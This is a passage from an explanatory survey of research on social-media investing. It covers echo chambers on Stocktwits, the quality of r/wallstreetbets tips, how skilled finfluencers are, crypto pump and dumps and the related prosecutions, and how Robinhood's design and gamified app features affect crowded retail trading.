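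Pedersen's model also predicts that trading will fall before the price does, because people trade when their views change, and views settle while the share is still expensive. GameStop fits this prediction, since its trading volume and volatility later fell back to about their 2020 levels while the price stayed far higher. But Pedersen wrote the model after the event, so GameStop illustrates the prediction rather than testing it. *The Rise of Reddit* applies Pedersen's categories to Reddit users and classes about 8 percent as fanatics, 4 percent as rational and 88 percent as naive.

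### Winners talk more

If people are readier to talk about their gains than their losses, they can mislead even readers who never count the same information twice. Suppose 1,000 people each make a bet that has a 10 percent chance of gaining $500 and otherwise loses $60. On average they lose $4. If 80 percent of the winners post about it but only 10 percent of the losers do, readers see 80 posts about gains and 90 about losses. The average result across those posts is a gain of about $204.

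A safer investment benefits much less. If it gains either $4 or $6 with equal probability, and people who got $6 are the ones who talk more, the average in the posts is $5.78 instead of the true $5. More generally, suppose the chance that someone reports a result R is a + bR. If results have mean μ and variance σ², the average that listeners hear is too high by

bσ²/(a + bμ).

When people post about their gains more often than their losses, a trading strategy looks better than it is. The exaggeration grows with the variance of the strategy's returns, so the riskiest strategies look best, even if every post is true. Pedersen cites Han, Hirshleifer and Walden's 2022 model as showing how this biased telling can spread active investment strategies.

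Pedersen describes research with Facebook data in which people whose friends had seen recent gains in house prices became more optimistic about housing, bought larger houses and paid more for them. This shows how people respond to their friends' gains, but not that winners talk more than losers. Any bias towards talking about wins may be weaker on r/wallstreetbets than elsewhere, since the forum has a label for losses and a spectacular loss can attract a lot of attention, though small, dull losses probably still go unmentioned.

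### Choosing whom to hear

Forum users also choose whose posts appear in their feed. *Echo Chambers* (Cookson, Engelberg and Mullins, 2021) examines this choice on Stocktwits, where users can mark a post as bullish (expecting a rise) or bearish (expecting a fall). The data cover 33 million posts by nearly 400,000 users between January 2013 and June 2020, along with 14.3 million decisions to follow someone.

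On Stocktwits, bulls were five times as likely as bears to follow someone who was bullish about the same share. Over 50 days, a bull consequently saw 62 more bullish messages and 24 fewer bearish ones than a bear did. In a stricter comparison of bulls and bears in the same share on the same day, declaring oneself a bull raised the rate of following other bulls by 41 percent. Stocktwits did little to recommend accounts, so an algorithm can't explain most of this pattern.

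Cookson and colleagues found that users who said they had just traded were two to three times as likely to follow people who agreed with them as users who expressed the same view without trading. This tendency nearly doubled around companies' earnings announcements, when new information should have brought opinions together. Self-described professionals showed it too, though less strongly.

The posts were poor guides to begin with. Over the five trading days after a user declared a bullish or bearish view, the share moved against that view by an average of 1.9 percent in abnormal returns. The figure was 2.3 percent for users whose feeds had contained only one side during the previous month, and about a percentage point lower for those with an even mix. That doesn't prove that one-sided feeds cause bad decisions, because people who choose such feeds may be worse investors anyway.

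Echo chambers don't necessarily push prices in one direction, because two equally large camps of bulls and bears would mostly trade with each other. Cookson and colleagues found more trading when messages were divided this way. But about 80 percent of the marked posts on Stocktwits were bullish, so the camps were far from equal. A user in the bullish camp would hear the same optimistic argument from many people, and persuasion bias does the most damage under those conditions.

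### When enthusiasm is contagious

Pedersen notes that the economist Robert Shiller compared the spread of investment ideas to an epidemic. If each newly convinced person convinces half another person on average, one enthusiast eventually produces a group of two. If the figure is 0.9, the group reaches ten. If it is above 1, the group keeps growing until there is no one left to persuade. A small increase in how readily people pass on an idea can therefore determine whether it reaches a few people or becomes a craze.

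A few discussions on r/wallstreetbets attract a large part of users' attention. Individual mistakes therefore cancel out less, even when everyone starts with an independent opinion. Suppose 1,000 users post their views, one post gets 20 percent of readers' attention and the rest share the remainder equally. The average opinion readers see, weighted by attention, then varies as much as a simple average of only about 25 independent opinions, so one person's whim can noticeably shift demand.

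Contagion is hard to prove, since two users may become excited in the same week only because both saw the price jump. Retail trading tends to follow discussion on r/wallstreetbets, and that discussion is associated with bubble-like price movements. In the GameStop episode, posts with proof of a stake multiplied before the main surge, but the same users were also following the news.

### Forum research before GameStop

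These mechanisms can operate even when the original idea is good. Forums also let people share real knowledge about companies, and Chen, De, Hu and Hwang reported in 2014 that investors' posts on social media help predict returns. The best test of this on r/wallstreetbets concerns its "due diligence" reports, in which users argue for buying or selling a particular share.

*Place Your Bets* (Bradley, Hanousek and colleagues, 2024) compared these reports before and after the GameStop squeeze. The team's early work covered 1,878 reports from 2018 to 2020, according to LeCompte's *Wallstreetbets Contributors and Users Skilled*. In the paper's 2021 draft, shares gained an average of 1.1 percent in the two days around a buy recommendation, another 2 percent over the following month, and nearly 5 percent over the following quarter. Bradley told the personal-finance site Money that he had expected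 the forum to attract uninformed investors.

Readers' own buying could explain some of the rise, but probably not all of it. The gains continued for months rather than fading, and the recommendations also predicted news about the companies' cash flows, which forum users can't easily change by buying shares. Retail investors also seemed able to judge the reports' quality, because they were more likely to buy after reports that were followed by larger returns.

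After the squeeze, the recommendations no longer predicted returns. Bradley and colleagues found that a much larger share of reports emphasised price pressure, such as the prospect of a squeeze, or shares that were already attracting attention. The loss of predictive value was concentrated in those reports. Retail trades made just after a due diligence report also stopped being particularly informative.

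Newcomers could produce this result even if the experienced researchers were as good as before. Suppose a forum has 100 reports, half of them by careful authors whose picks gain 4 percent, and the rest gain nothing. The average gain is 2 percent. If 900 uninformed reports arrive and their picks gain nothing, the average falls to 0.2 percent, although the 50 good reports are still there. According to Such Science's *New study finds Wallstreetbets tips have declined in predictive value since 2021*, Bradley and colleagues think the forum may still be useful to investors who can recognise the better research. That research has become harder to find, and a reader who just follows the most popular posts may not find it at all.

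The decline fits an influx of weaker material better than another possible explanation, that professionals began to read the forum and traded on good reports before slower readers could profit. Professional trading should have affected the most insightful reports most, but the decline came mainly from reports about price pressure and popular shares.

Some researchers doubt that the forum was ever much use. In *Is there good investment advice on r/wallstreetbets*, Wildi found little or no signal about future prices in either the forum's overall mood or its due diligence reports, except for meme stocks such as GameStop and AMC. Elon University describes research co-written by its professor Thibaut Morillon that found no evidence that following r/wallstreetbets is a winning strategy. These results depend on the period and on which posts count as recommendations, so they don't directly contradict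 a finding about research reports before 2021, but they are a reason not to treat the early gains as typical of the forum.

### Arguments about companies and arguments about charts

Chen, Peng and Zhou (2024) make a broader comparison in *Wisdom or Whims*, using 96 million Stocktwits posts by about 840,000 users from January 2010 to June 2023. They separate fundamental analysis, which looks at things like a company's earnings and products, from technical analysis, which looks for patterns in past prices and trading. To do this, they had the language model GPT-4 label 20,000 posts for each task, then trained a smaller model on those labels to sort the rest.

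Only 31 percent of posts contained a recognisable strategy. Of those, 44 percent discussed fundamentals, a little under 30 percent used technical analysis, and the rest took other approaches, such as betting on mergers. Chen and colleagues then compared the balance of bullish and bearish posts about each share with its return the next day. Shares with the most bullish fundamental posts beat those with the most bearish by 0.026 percent, but shares with the most bullish technical posts did worse than those with the most bearish by 0.032 percent.

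Those differences are tiny for one day, but they add up. A portfolio that bet against the technical posts earned about 10 percent a year. An ordinary investor probably couldn't match that, because it requires frequent trading in many stocks, including short selling, so the result is more useful as evidence about the quality of the posts. The gains after bullish fundamental posts did not reverse in the following weeks, which suggests that their authors had useful information and had not merely attracted buyers.

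Chen and colleagues also compared the 180 days before and after the start of the GameStop squeeze. Posts of every type became less informative, technical posts most of all. Technical posts were more informative when self-described professionals wrote a larger share of the messages about a company, so the researchers suspect that inexperienced newcomers caused the decline. The same pattern appeared on r/wallstreetbets, where quality was measured differently.

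Stocktwits posts also correlate with actual trades. Retail investors' order imbalance was higher when posts during market hours were more bullish, but it was much more weakly related to posts from the night before. Chen and colleagues split the order imbalance into a part that the posts could explain and a part that they couldn't. The unexplained part predicted higher returns, so some retail investors seem to have useful information that they don't share on the forum.

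To study sudden crowding, Chen and colleagues looked at the ten shares whose number of Robinhood holders grew by the largest percentage each day from May 2018 to August 2020. Bullish posts of every kind predicted that a share would be among them. The link was strongest for technical posts, which were not the most informative and were the type followed by lower returns.

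## Are the finfluencers with the most followers worth following?

*Finfluencers* (Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues, 2024) examined 72 million Stocktwits messages by more than 29,000 people and found that the better stock pickers tended to have fewer followers. If investors moved their attention to whoever had the best record, the pattern would be the opposite, because bad advisers would gradually lose their audience.

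The researchers define finfluencers broadly, counting nearly everyone who posts on the site often enough to have a measurable record. The median person in the data had 10 followers, and the most popular had 489,704. Most of these people are therefore ordinary investors who post their opinions, but the range in follower counts lets them compare those who have an audience with those who don't.

### From messages to a track record

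The messages run from July 2013 to January 2017. Bloomberg used software to score each one as positive, neutral or negative about a share, and 77 percent were neutral. For each person, share and day, Kakhbod and colleagues counted one bullish call if positive messages outnumbered negative ones, and one bearish call if negative messages outnumbered positive ones. They then looked at the share's abnormal return over the next 20 trading days, about a month.

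Suppose someone posts three positive messages and one negative message about a share on Monday, which together count as a bullish call. Over the next month the share's abnormal return is −4 percent, so the call scores −4. On Tuesday the same person is bearish about another share, whose abnormal return is −6 percent. That call scores +6, so the person's average is +1 percent a month.

The median person in the study averaged −0.37 percent a month on this measure. The mean was −0.67 percent, or about −8 percent a year.

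### How much of the record is luck?

Share prices move so much that a few lucky calls can make anyone look clever. The median standard error of these records was 2.86 percentage points, which means that chance alone would often shift a person's average by about 3 points in either direction. If nobody had any skill, about 5 percent of people would still pass the usual test of statistical significance. 19.5 percent passed, so some people's records reflected more than luck, but the test doesn't show which ones.

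Kakhbod and colleagues therefore start from the equation

measured skill = true skill + luck,

where luck follows a bell curve as wide as that person's standard error. They assume that some people have positive true skill, some have exactly none, and some are "antiskilled", meaning that their calls are wrong more than chance would explain. Within the skilled and antiskilled groups, they assume that small values are more common than large ones. They then look for the group sizes and averages that would make the records they observed most likely. The best fit has five groups:

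| Group | Share of people | Average true abnormal return per month |
|---|---|---|
| Very skilled | 5.1% | +8.14% |
| Mildly skilled | 23.5% | +1.49% |
| Unskilled | 16.6% | 0 |
| Mildly antiskilled | 45.5% | −1.19% |
| Very antiskilled | 9.3% | −9.15% |

Kakhbod and colleagues classify 28 percent of finfluencers as skilled, with abnormal returns of up to 2.6 percent a month, 17 percent as unskilled, and 55 percent as antiskilled, with abnormal returns of −2.3 percent a month. These figures vary slightly between drafts of the paper, and between the text and the table of this draft. The averages are a little misleading because a few extreme finfluencers have a large effect on them. The very antiskilled are about a sixth of the antiskilled but account for roughly three-fifths of that group's losses.

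We can use these estimates to judge how likely someone with a good record is to be skilled. If someone's calls have earned 2 percent a month, with the median standard error of 2.86 percentage points, the fitted model implies a 37 percent chance that they are skilled and a 43 percent chance that they are antiskilled. The record is encouraging, but bad judgement with good luck is still a more likely explanation than skill, because the record is very noisy and antiskilled people are common. If the standard error were only half a point, the same record would imply a more than 99 percent chance of skill.

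Few finfluencers have records clear enough to show whether they are skilled or antiskilled. In slides for a January 2025 talk, Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2025) classed under 3 percent as unambiguously skilled and under 5 percent as unambiguously antiskilled. The finding that 55 percent are antiskilled is therefore an estimate for the whole group and doesn't show which individuals are antiskilled.

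The line between unskilled and antiskilled is also less firm than it looks in the table. Someone who loses 0.1 percent a month counts as antiskilled, although followers would hardly notice the loss. If the assumed shape is right, about a tenth of everyone in the data is mildly antiskilled and loses less than 0.3 percent a month. A different assumption about the shape could move many of them into the unskilled group. I put more weight on the broader result that well under half of these people had any useful skill.

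### Why the worse advisers have more followers

Kakhbod and colleagues counted followers in February 2018, a year after the last messages in their sample, so the audience had had some time to learn. Even so, finfluencers with more followers were less likely to be skilled and more likely to be antiskilled.

The best predictor of popularity was how much people posted. Someone who posted twice as many messages as an otherwise similar person had about two-thirds more followers. Frequent posters were also worse advisers. The researchers estimated that someone who posted ten times as many messages was 3.3 percentage points less likely to be skilled, 2.5 points more likely to be unskilled, and 0.9 points more likely to be antiskilled. Posting more may attract followers, but people may also post more because they have an audience.

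Antiskilled people were also more optimistic, and they tended to recommend shares that had just gone up or that others were already excited about. Skilled people more often went against recent returns, the news and the general mood. A person who made only positive calls was about 3 points less likely to be skilled, and 4 points more likely to be antiskilled, than someone whose calls were half positive and half negative. Negative messages were a somewhat better sign when they concerned shares that were hard to sell short, whose prices professionals have the most trouble correcting.

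These habits better explain why the advice was bad than why it was popular. Finfluencers who posted more positive messages had only slightly more followers, and those who chased recent returns had slightly fewer. The Swiss Finance Institute's *Finfluencers under the Microscope* (2026), an article about the research, attributes popularity to frequent, entertaining engagement. The data support the link with frequency well, but they don't directly measure how entertaining anyone was.

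Competition might still remove bad advisers if followers could recognise them, but recognising them takes a long time. Suppose a finfluencer's calls really lose 1.19 percent a month, the average for the mildly antiskilled, and the record has the median standard error. To rule out bad luck, a follower would need about 23 times as many independent calls as the record contains. Most people will have given up or found someone else by then, and a good month may persuade others to stay. As the evidence on echo chambers showed, many also prefer to follow people who agree with them.

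Kakhbod and colleagues add a model in which followers value being entertained as well as being right. An adviser's visibility depends on how much they post and how many people already follow them, and new followers tend to choose whoever is more visible. Let π be an adviser's reward per follower, c the cost of keeping people engaged and F the number of followers. A bad adviser eventually overtakes a good one if, at some point,

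(π/c) × F is larger for the bad adviser.

Suppose a careful analyst has 1,000 followers and a careless one has 600, and both earn the same per follower. If careless posts take a quarter as much effort, the careless adviser earns from 600 followers for the effort that gets the careful one 250, and wins in the end. Because the model assumes that followers learn slowly, it can't explain why they do. It does show how low-effort content can beat good content even when nobody is lying. In the data, skill persisted over time, but skilled people did not stay on the site longer than the others.

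As a result, the most visible opinions are a little too optimistic. On a scale where 0 is neutral and 100 is wholly positive, antiskilled people were on average 2.5 points more positive about a share than skilled people. The gap was small, but it appeared on most days, and many people shared the extra optimism, so it did not cancel out. Messages from the less skilled groups peaked when prices did, after a rise and before a fall.

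### How far the result reaches

Anyone can post on Stocktwits, and no editor checks the advice. Kakhbod and colleagues cite research that found that 56 percent of contributors to Seeking Alpha, which selects its articles, and about 94 percent of professional analysts were skilled. The methods differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the ranking suggests that selection helps. The Stocktwits result may not hold for finfluencers on platforms with stricter standards. It also predates GameStop and the rise of short investment videos. Since Stocktwits posts became less informative after the GameStop squeeze, there is little reason to think the typical adviser there has improved.

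A month is a short time to judge an investment. Kakhbod and colleagues got broadly similar results for periods from 1 to 20 trading days, but someone who correctly predicts that a company will do well over five years could still look antiskilled. The trades are also hypothetical. The researchers assume that a follower acts on every call after the market closes, stakes the same amount each time and pays no trading costs. Real followers choose which tips to act on, and the study doesn't measure their profits.

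Another difficulty is that the periods used to measure returns overlap. Someone who recommends the same share every day for a month makes about twenty calls, but their results depend on largely the same price movements. If the standard errors don't fully allow for this, the model will classify some good luck as skill and some bad luck as antiskill. Other research on the average Stocktwits message is mixed. Kakhbod and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Giannini, Irvine and Shu in which more optimistic messages went with lower future returns. They also cite Cookson, Lu, Mullins and Niessner (2022), who found that positive sentiment predicted higher returns. Kakhbod and colleagues get the same result as the 2022 study when they pool everyone in their own data.

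### When the adviser profits from the tip

People can give bad advice sincerely, and the Stocktwits data do not show what they were paid or what they owned. Conflicts of interest are a bigger worry in cryptocurrencies, where many tokens are so small that a burst of buying can move the price. According to ProMarket's *Crypto Influencers Give Poor Investment Advice and the SEC Is Taking Notice* (2023), the US Federal Trade Commission reported in June 2022 that people had lost nearly $1 billion to crypto scams since the start of 2021, about half of it to scams on social media.

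In *The Crypto-influencers*, Merkley, Pacelli and colleagues (2024) studied about 36,000 tweets by 180 of the most prominent crypto influencers, covering more than 1,600 crypto assets over the two years to December 2022. According to the Kelley School of Business, where three of the researchers work, prices rose by an average of 1.83 percent in the first day after a tweet, then fell 1.02 percent between the second and fifth days. The average cumulative return was −2.24 percent by day 10 and −6.53 percent by day 30. Someone who bought a small, lesser-known token on the day of the tweet and held it for 30 days lost 7.9 percent on average, which would amount to 62.8 percent over a year of such trades.

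A follower could make money only by buying almost immediately and selling within a day or two. The influencer, who knows when the tweet is coming, can buy beforehand. An influencer who owns $100,000 of a token and sells after the average first-day rise makes $1,830. A bigger audience may well produce a bigger rise.

This pattern fits a "pump and dump", in which someone buys an asset, talks up its price and sells to the people who believed them. It would also appear if honest but excitable influencers attracted buyers who soon lost interest, and Merkley says only that the results are consistent with pump and dumps. Popularity was a bad sign here too, at least among self-described experts, since the largest losses followed tweets by those with many followers. Crypto prices in general collapsed in 2022, but that alone would not explain this difference.

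Payment from a token's promoters is a simpler motive, because the influencer doesn't have to trade. blocmates' *200+ Influencers Named in Paid Crypto Promotion Leak, Few Disclosed Ads* (2025) describes a leaked list of more than 160 influencers, with prices from $50 to $60,000 per post. Fewer than 5 percent of those who accepted deals reportedly labelled the posts as promotions. The list comes from a pseudonymous investigator, so the percentage only indicates that hidden payment may be common.

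### The Atlas Trading case

In the largest American case of this kind, prosecutors charged eight men in December 2022 with running a pump and dump in shares through social media. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Fraud Enforcement at Stake in Influencers' Pump-and-Dump Appeal*, the defendants had nearly 2 million followers combined and had co-founded Atlas Trading, a Discord forum with more than 250,000 members. Prosecutors allege that the men bought shares, recommended them while implying that they would keep holding, and then secretly sold them to their followers, making $114 million in profit.

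One defendant, Daniel Knight, pleaded guilty in March 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Edward Constantinescu et al*. A year later the trial judge dismissed the case against the others because, in the judge's view, prosecutors had accused them only of depriving followers of useful information, which the fraud laws do not treat as property.

An appeals court reversed that decision in October 2025. Engelhardt (2025) reasoned in the court's opinion, *United States v. Constantinescu*, that the followers had handed over money, and that tricking people into doing so can be fraud. Prosecutors don't have to show that the followers were left poorer. It also doesn't matter that the followers received shares at the market price, or that the defendants wanted to profit rather than hurt anyone.

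The court had to assume that the allegations were true, so it did not decide whether anybody had lied. Perry Matlock, one of the defendants, maintains his innocence. In *Case Status*, he argues that posts such as "holding" or "adding" contain no false statements about any company, and that a speaker's own trading plans do not change what a buyer gets. As of April 2026, the case was before a new judge, with no trial date.

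Matlock's argument is strongest for an investor who cares only about a company's earnings. It is weaker in a craze, where the price depends on whether other people keep holding the stock. GameStop buyers trusted people who posted proof of a large stake, and they would have wanted to know if one of those people was already selling.

On 1 June 2026, a jury convicted another market commentator, Andrew Left, on a similar theory. His firm, Citron Research, had mocked GameStop's buyers in 2021. Prosecutors said that Left used social media, newsletters and television to move share prices while secretly trading in ways that contradicted his public statements. Bloomberg Government's *Andrew Left Conviction Is a Social Media Securities Fraud Signal* (2026), whose lead author used to work on the Atlas prosecution, calls the verdict the first criminal trial conviction for social-media securities fraud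 of this kind. On the article's reading, commentators need not reveal every trade, but when they speak they must not mislead by leaving out facts.

### Can rules for finfluencers protect their followers?

Prosecutions come after the losses, so regulators have also tried to change how finfluencers behave beforehand. IOSCO's *Finfluencers* (2025), a report by the international organisation of securities regulators, proposes that national authorities make clear when their rules apply to finfluencers. It suggests standard disclaimers showing whether a post is advice and whether somebody paid for it. It also proposes that brokers and other firms that hire finfluencers check for conflicts of interest. Each country decides whether to adopt these recommendations.

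Most of the regulators IOSCO surveyed thought finfluencers could help people learn about investing, and some had worked with them on campaigns against fraud. In an Australian survey that IOSCO cites, 28 percent of people aged 18 to 21 followed at least one finfluencer, and 64 percent of those followers said they had changed some financial behaviour as a result. That is about 18 percent of the age group, though the survey doesn't show whether the changes were for the better.

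Britain and India have used firmer measures. In May 2024 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority charged nine people, several of them reality-television personalities, over the promotion of currency trading on Instagram. India's regulator, SEBI, barred the firms it supervises from working with unregistered people who give investment advice. In January 2025 it added that people who say they only teach investing must use share prices at least three months old, which makes it harder to present stock tips as teaching.

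It is unclear whether measures like these change what followers do. There is better evidence that pressure from regulators changes who posts, and not always helpfully. *Viral but Vanishing* (Babolmorad, Bossaerts and Massoud, 2025) finds that investment professionals became much less active on social media after 2018, and attributes this to pressure from the SEC. Professionals had been far more likely than ordinary users to write posts that went viral. Because they could lose their licences and careers, a rule can silence them while anonymous enthusiasts keep posting.

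Disclosure can warn followers about a paid promotion or a hidden sale, but a sincere adviser with poor judgement has nothing to disclose. Kakhbod and colleagues therefore used their model to test changes to the platform. Giving good advisers more visibility helped the skilled most, while penalising poor content worked best against the antiskilled. Both changes would require the platform to know which advisers are good. Ranking them by past returns would not be enough, because even if none of the 29,000 people had any skill, about 700 would have statistically significant positive records by luck.

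## How much do trading apps add to the crowding?

People who get a tip from a forum or a finfluencer usually have to open a trading app to act on it, and the app shows them other shares as well. Robinhood was the first broker to offer commission-free trading in a simple mobile app. In May 2020 it had about 13 million users, half of them first-time investors. Its customers traded far more often than those of older brokers, and critics accused it of making investing feel like a game. New members had to scratch off images that looked like a lottery ticket to get a free share.

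An app like this may encourage attention-induced trading, which means buying a share because you noticed it, rather than because you judged its value. Attention affects buying more than selling. Nobody can study the thousands of shares available, so people tend to buy from the few they notice. Most can sell only what they own, which for the average Robinhood user was shares in about three companies. If many people notice the same share on the same day, their purchases concentrate in it, while their sales remain more spread out.

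### What Robinhood's customers bought

In *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns*, Barber, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested this with data that Robinhood made public. Until August 2020 anyone could look up how many of its customers held a particular share, and a website called Robintrack recorded the numbers about once an hour from May 2018. On the afternoon of 3 August 2020, for example, 645,535 customers held Apple. A customer with $20 of Apple counts as much as one with $20,000, and the count doesn't change when someone adds to an existing holding.

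In their July 2021 draft, Barber and colleagues identified the ten shares that gained the most holders on Robinhood each day. Those ten accounted for 35 percent of all gains in holders. Among American retail investors in general, the ten most heavily bought shares accounted for 24 percent of net buying. Selling was less concentrated in both groups, at 25 and 14 percent, as one would expect if attention mainly affects buying. The general figures include Robinhood's customers, so the difference between them and other brokers' customers is probably larger than 11 percentage points.

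The researchers then looked for days when a share suddenly became much more popular. Each day, they took the shares that had at least 100 holders the day before and had since gained more, and ranked them by percentage growth in holders. They called the top 0.5 percent "herding episodes", which gave them 4,884 cases, or about nine a day. The episodes show that people bought the same shares around the same time, but not necessarily that they copied one another.

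Most of these shares jumped in price on the day of the episode, although about a third fell sharply. The average change was a 14 percent rise. Over the next 20 trading days, their average abnormal return was −4.7 percent, and almost two-thirds did worse than the market. If the rest of the market stood still, a $10 share that followed these averages would open at $11.10 on the day of the episode, close at $11.40 and be worth about $10.86 a month later. Someone who already owned it would still be ahead, but people who bought during the rush would have lost money.

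The losses were larger after bigger rushes of buying. When Barber and colleagues included every share whose number of holders had grown by at least 10 percent in a day, the average abnormal return over the following month was −1.8 percent. When they required growth of at least 750 percent, it was −19.6 percent, though only 45 cases qualified. Companies worth more than $1 billion showed no such losses. Both patterns suggest that the buying itself had pushed prices too high, since a rush of small purchases can move a small company's share price much more easily than a large one's.

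Shares that jump often fall back a little even without a crowd of new buyers. After allowing for that, losses were still 2.6 to 2.9 percent over five days. Losses also followed episodes in which the price had dropped overnight, which an ordinary reversal wouldn't explain. Short selling increased around the episodes, so some professionals were probably betting against the crowd, but not enough to prevent the overpricing.

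### Is it the app or the people who choose it?

Inexperienced investors might crowd into the same shares whichever app they used. To find out what Robinhood's customers contributed, Barber and colleagues used an outage study, comparing trading while the app was unexpectedly down with trading at normal times. The app failed for almost the whole trading day on 2 March 2020, and for shorter periods on 3 March and 18 June, while customers of other brokers could still trade. The table shows how retail investors' share of all trading changed on 2 March.

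| Shares | Usual retail share of trading | Fall during the outage |
|---|---|---|
| All shares | 12.1% | 0.7 points |
| 50 most popular on Robinhood | 14.6% | 5.2 points |
| 50 most likely to attract attention | 17.7% | 4.9 points |

The last group consists of shares in which the researchers predicted herding episodes, based on price jumps, trading volume, news coverage and Google searches. The outage cut retail trading in those shares by more than a quarter, compared with 6 percent across all shares. Unusually heavy trading probably didn't cause the outage and so distort the comparison, because volume that day was only the twelfth highest of the 21 days around it. Researchers have since used ChatGPT outages in a similar way.

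This is strong evidence that Robinhood's customers preferred attention-grabbing shares. But an outage cuts off the app and its customers together, so it doesn't show what the same people would have bought on a different app.

Better evidence comes from the Robinhood app's list of 20 "top movers", which ranked stocks by how far their prices had moved that day in either direction. Most financial websites list risers and fallers separately and give the risers more prominence. If the list influenced people, Robinhood's customers should have bought big fallers about as readily as big risers, while other retail investors favoured the risers. Barber and colleagues found that pattern. Among retail investors in general, a faller attracted about 133 fewer net purchases than a riser of the same rank, which is as large as the effect of dropping ten places in the ranking. Robinhood's customers bought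 slightly more of the fallers than the risers.

The app left companies worth less than $300 million off the list, which allowed a sharper test of whether the list increased buying or Robinhood simply attracted more bargain hunters. A company worth $301 million is hardly different from one worth $299 million, but only the first could appear. The researchers compared companies just above the limit with companies just below it whose prices had moved by similar amounts. Buying by Robinhood's customers jumped at the $300 million line but not at $250 million, where the app treated companies on both sides alike. The same customers could buy shares on either side of the line, so the kind of person who uses Robinhood can't explain the difference.

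The list therefore caused some of the crowding. It is harder to say how much, because this test covers only small companies near the limit, and the researchers had to reconstruct the list from overnight price changes. Much of the crowding probably had other causes. Barber and colleagues also looked for equally unusual bursts of buying among all retail investors, and these included 73 percent of the Robinhood episodes. Part of that overlap is automatic, since Robinhood's customers made roughly 30 percent of the daily trades at the largest retail brokers. But people on other apps also saw the same news, price jumps and forum posts.

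### Experiments with points, confetti and lists

Researchers can separate the effects of an app's design from self-selection more cleanly by randomly assigning people to different versions of the app. The Ontario Securities Commission (OSC), a Canadian regulator, did this to test two features: points for trading and a list of the most-traded shares (OSC 2022). The points were worth at most 8 cents. The experiment gave 2,430 participants $10,000 each in play money, according to the investor-education site GetSmarterAboutMoney.ca. Participants could trade between the seven simulated weeks.

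Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) ran a larger experiment, which Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues (2024) describe in *Digital engagement practices*. The 9,140 participants each received 50 pence, shown on screen as £10,000, and divided it among six companies' shares and three funds. Prices then moved unpredictably for five minutes. Every further trade cost 2 percent, and participants could earn money from a typing task instead, so the best plan was to invest once and not trade again. People with a plain version of the app still made 13.6 trades on average.

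Chapkovski, Khapko and Zoican, in *Trading Gamification and Investor Behavior*, tested what they call hedonic gamification, such as confetti and achievement badges. The OSC later ran a second trial, which included the option to copy the trades of a "high performing" user. These were the main results:

| Feature | Experiment | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Points of negligible value | OSC | 39% more trades |
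| Points and a £10 prize draw | Gathergood and colleagues | 12% more trades |
| Frequent notifications of price moves | Gathergood and colleagues | 11% more trades |
| Confetti and badges | Chapkovski and colleagues | 5.2% more trading volume |
| Flashing prices | Gathergood and colleagues | No clear effect on number of trades |
| Leaderboard of successful traders | Gathergood and colleagues | No clear effect on number of trades |
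| List of most-traded shares | OSC | 14% more likely to trade the listed shares |
| Copying a "high performing" user | GetSmarterAboutMoney.ca | 18% more trading in promoted shares |

Apps can increase trading without increasing crowding. If points lead people to make 39 percent more trades but don't affect which shares they choose, purchases and sales both rise by 39 percent. The order imbalance stays the same as a percentage of trading, although the rest of the market has to absorb 39 percent more in dollars. In the OSC's trial, a list of popular shares didn't lead people to trade more often, but it directed them towards the same companies, which makes their trades more correlated. Copy trading also makes trades more correlated, and OSC (2024) warns that it can increase risk-taking.

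Notifications may both prompt people to trade and draw their attention to particular shares. They appear to work on real customers as well. Research by Moss, cited by Gathergood and colleagues, found that alerts about price moves of 5 percent raised retail trading on Robinhood by 25 percent immediately afterwards. In the FCA's experiment, the alerts mentioned only individual companies, never the safer funds, and people who received them made a larger share of their trades in the riskiest investments. Their portfolios were no riskier by the end, though, perhaps because they bought and sold those investments in quick succession.

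Small stakes and a five-minute session make it hard to predict effects on someone's savings, so the experiments are better evidence of which features can influence people than of how much. Chapkovski and colleagues also let participants choose between platforms. They attribute 70 percent of the difference in trading activity to the kind of person who chose the gamified platform and 30 percent to gamification itself. By that split, if customers of a gamified app make 30 more trades a year than customers of a plain one, the game-like features would account for about nine of the extra trades.

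Self-selection is also the main problem with records from real accounts. In *Playing the market*, Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues (2025) grouped British trading apps by how many attention-grabbing features they had. The median user of an app with five or more such features made seven times as many trades as the median user of an app with one or none, and users of the feature-heavy apps had significantly lower returns. Almost all of that shortfall came from cryptocurrencies and contracts for difference (short-term bets on prices), which only the feature-heavy apps in the sample offered. The features may have led people to trade those products, or people who already wanted to trade them may have chosen those apps.

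### How the average holding can do well while crowded purchases do badly

Welch (2022), in *The Wisdom of the Robinhood Crowd*, used the same holder counts and came to a much more favourable view of Robinhood's customers. They bought more shares when the market crashed in March 2020 and benefited when it recovered. They were unusually interested in some industries, such as cannabis, but mostly favoured heavily traded shares of big companies. From mid-2018 to mid-2020, a portfolio built to represent their holdings had good timing and positive abnormal returns.

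Barber and colleagues also found that aggregate performance was not reliably different from zero. That is less favorable than Welch's result, but neither study found that the average holding did badly. The −4.7 percent applies only to the most crowded purchases, which were a small part of what customers owned.

By a rough calculation, losses from herding episodes had little effect on the average return of Robinhood's customers. If one customer's stake in one company counts as one holding, they had just under 15 million holdings on an average day. About nine herding episodes a day, with an average of 1,100 new holders each, added some 10,000 holdings a day, or about 200,000 over 20 trading days. That is 1.3 percent of the total. If all holdings were the same size, a loss of 4.7 percent on those would lower the average return by only about 0.06 percent a month, which good returns on large companies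 could easily outweigh.

But the crowd's portfolio isn't any one customer's account, and someone who bought one of the most crowded shares every week would have done much worse than the average holding. Welch's result also depends partly on the market's quick recovery in 2020. The same purchases would have looked less wise in a longer slump. The study is good evidence that Robinhood's customers weren't generally foolish investors, but it doesn't show that their crowded purchases were harmless.

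### Whose trading makes markets worse?

Crowded buying can also affect people who have never used Robinhood. Eaton, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Retail Trader Sophistication and Stock Market Quality*, compared outages at Robinhood with outages at traditional retail brokers. In shares that retail investors traded heavily, market-wide order imbalances were smaller, prices were steadier and trading was easier during Robinhood outages. The opposite happened during outages at the traditional brokers.

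The likely reason is the risk that market-makers take. Suppose 500 customers each want to buy one share and 500 each want to sell one. A market-maker can buy from the sellers, sell to the buyers and end up holding no shares. If 800 want to buy and 200 want to sell, it has to supply the other 600 shares itself and replace them later, perhaps at a higher price. It will charge more for taking that risk, and other investors pay the higher charge too. Customers of traditional brokers seem to reduce this problem, presumably because they more often take the other side of the trade.

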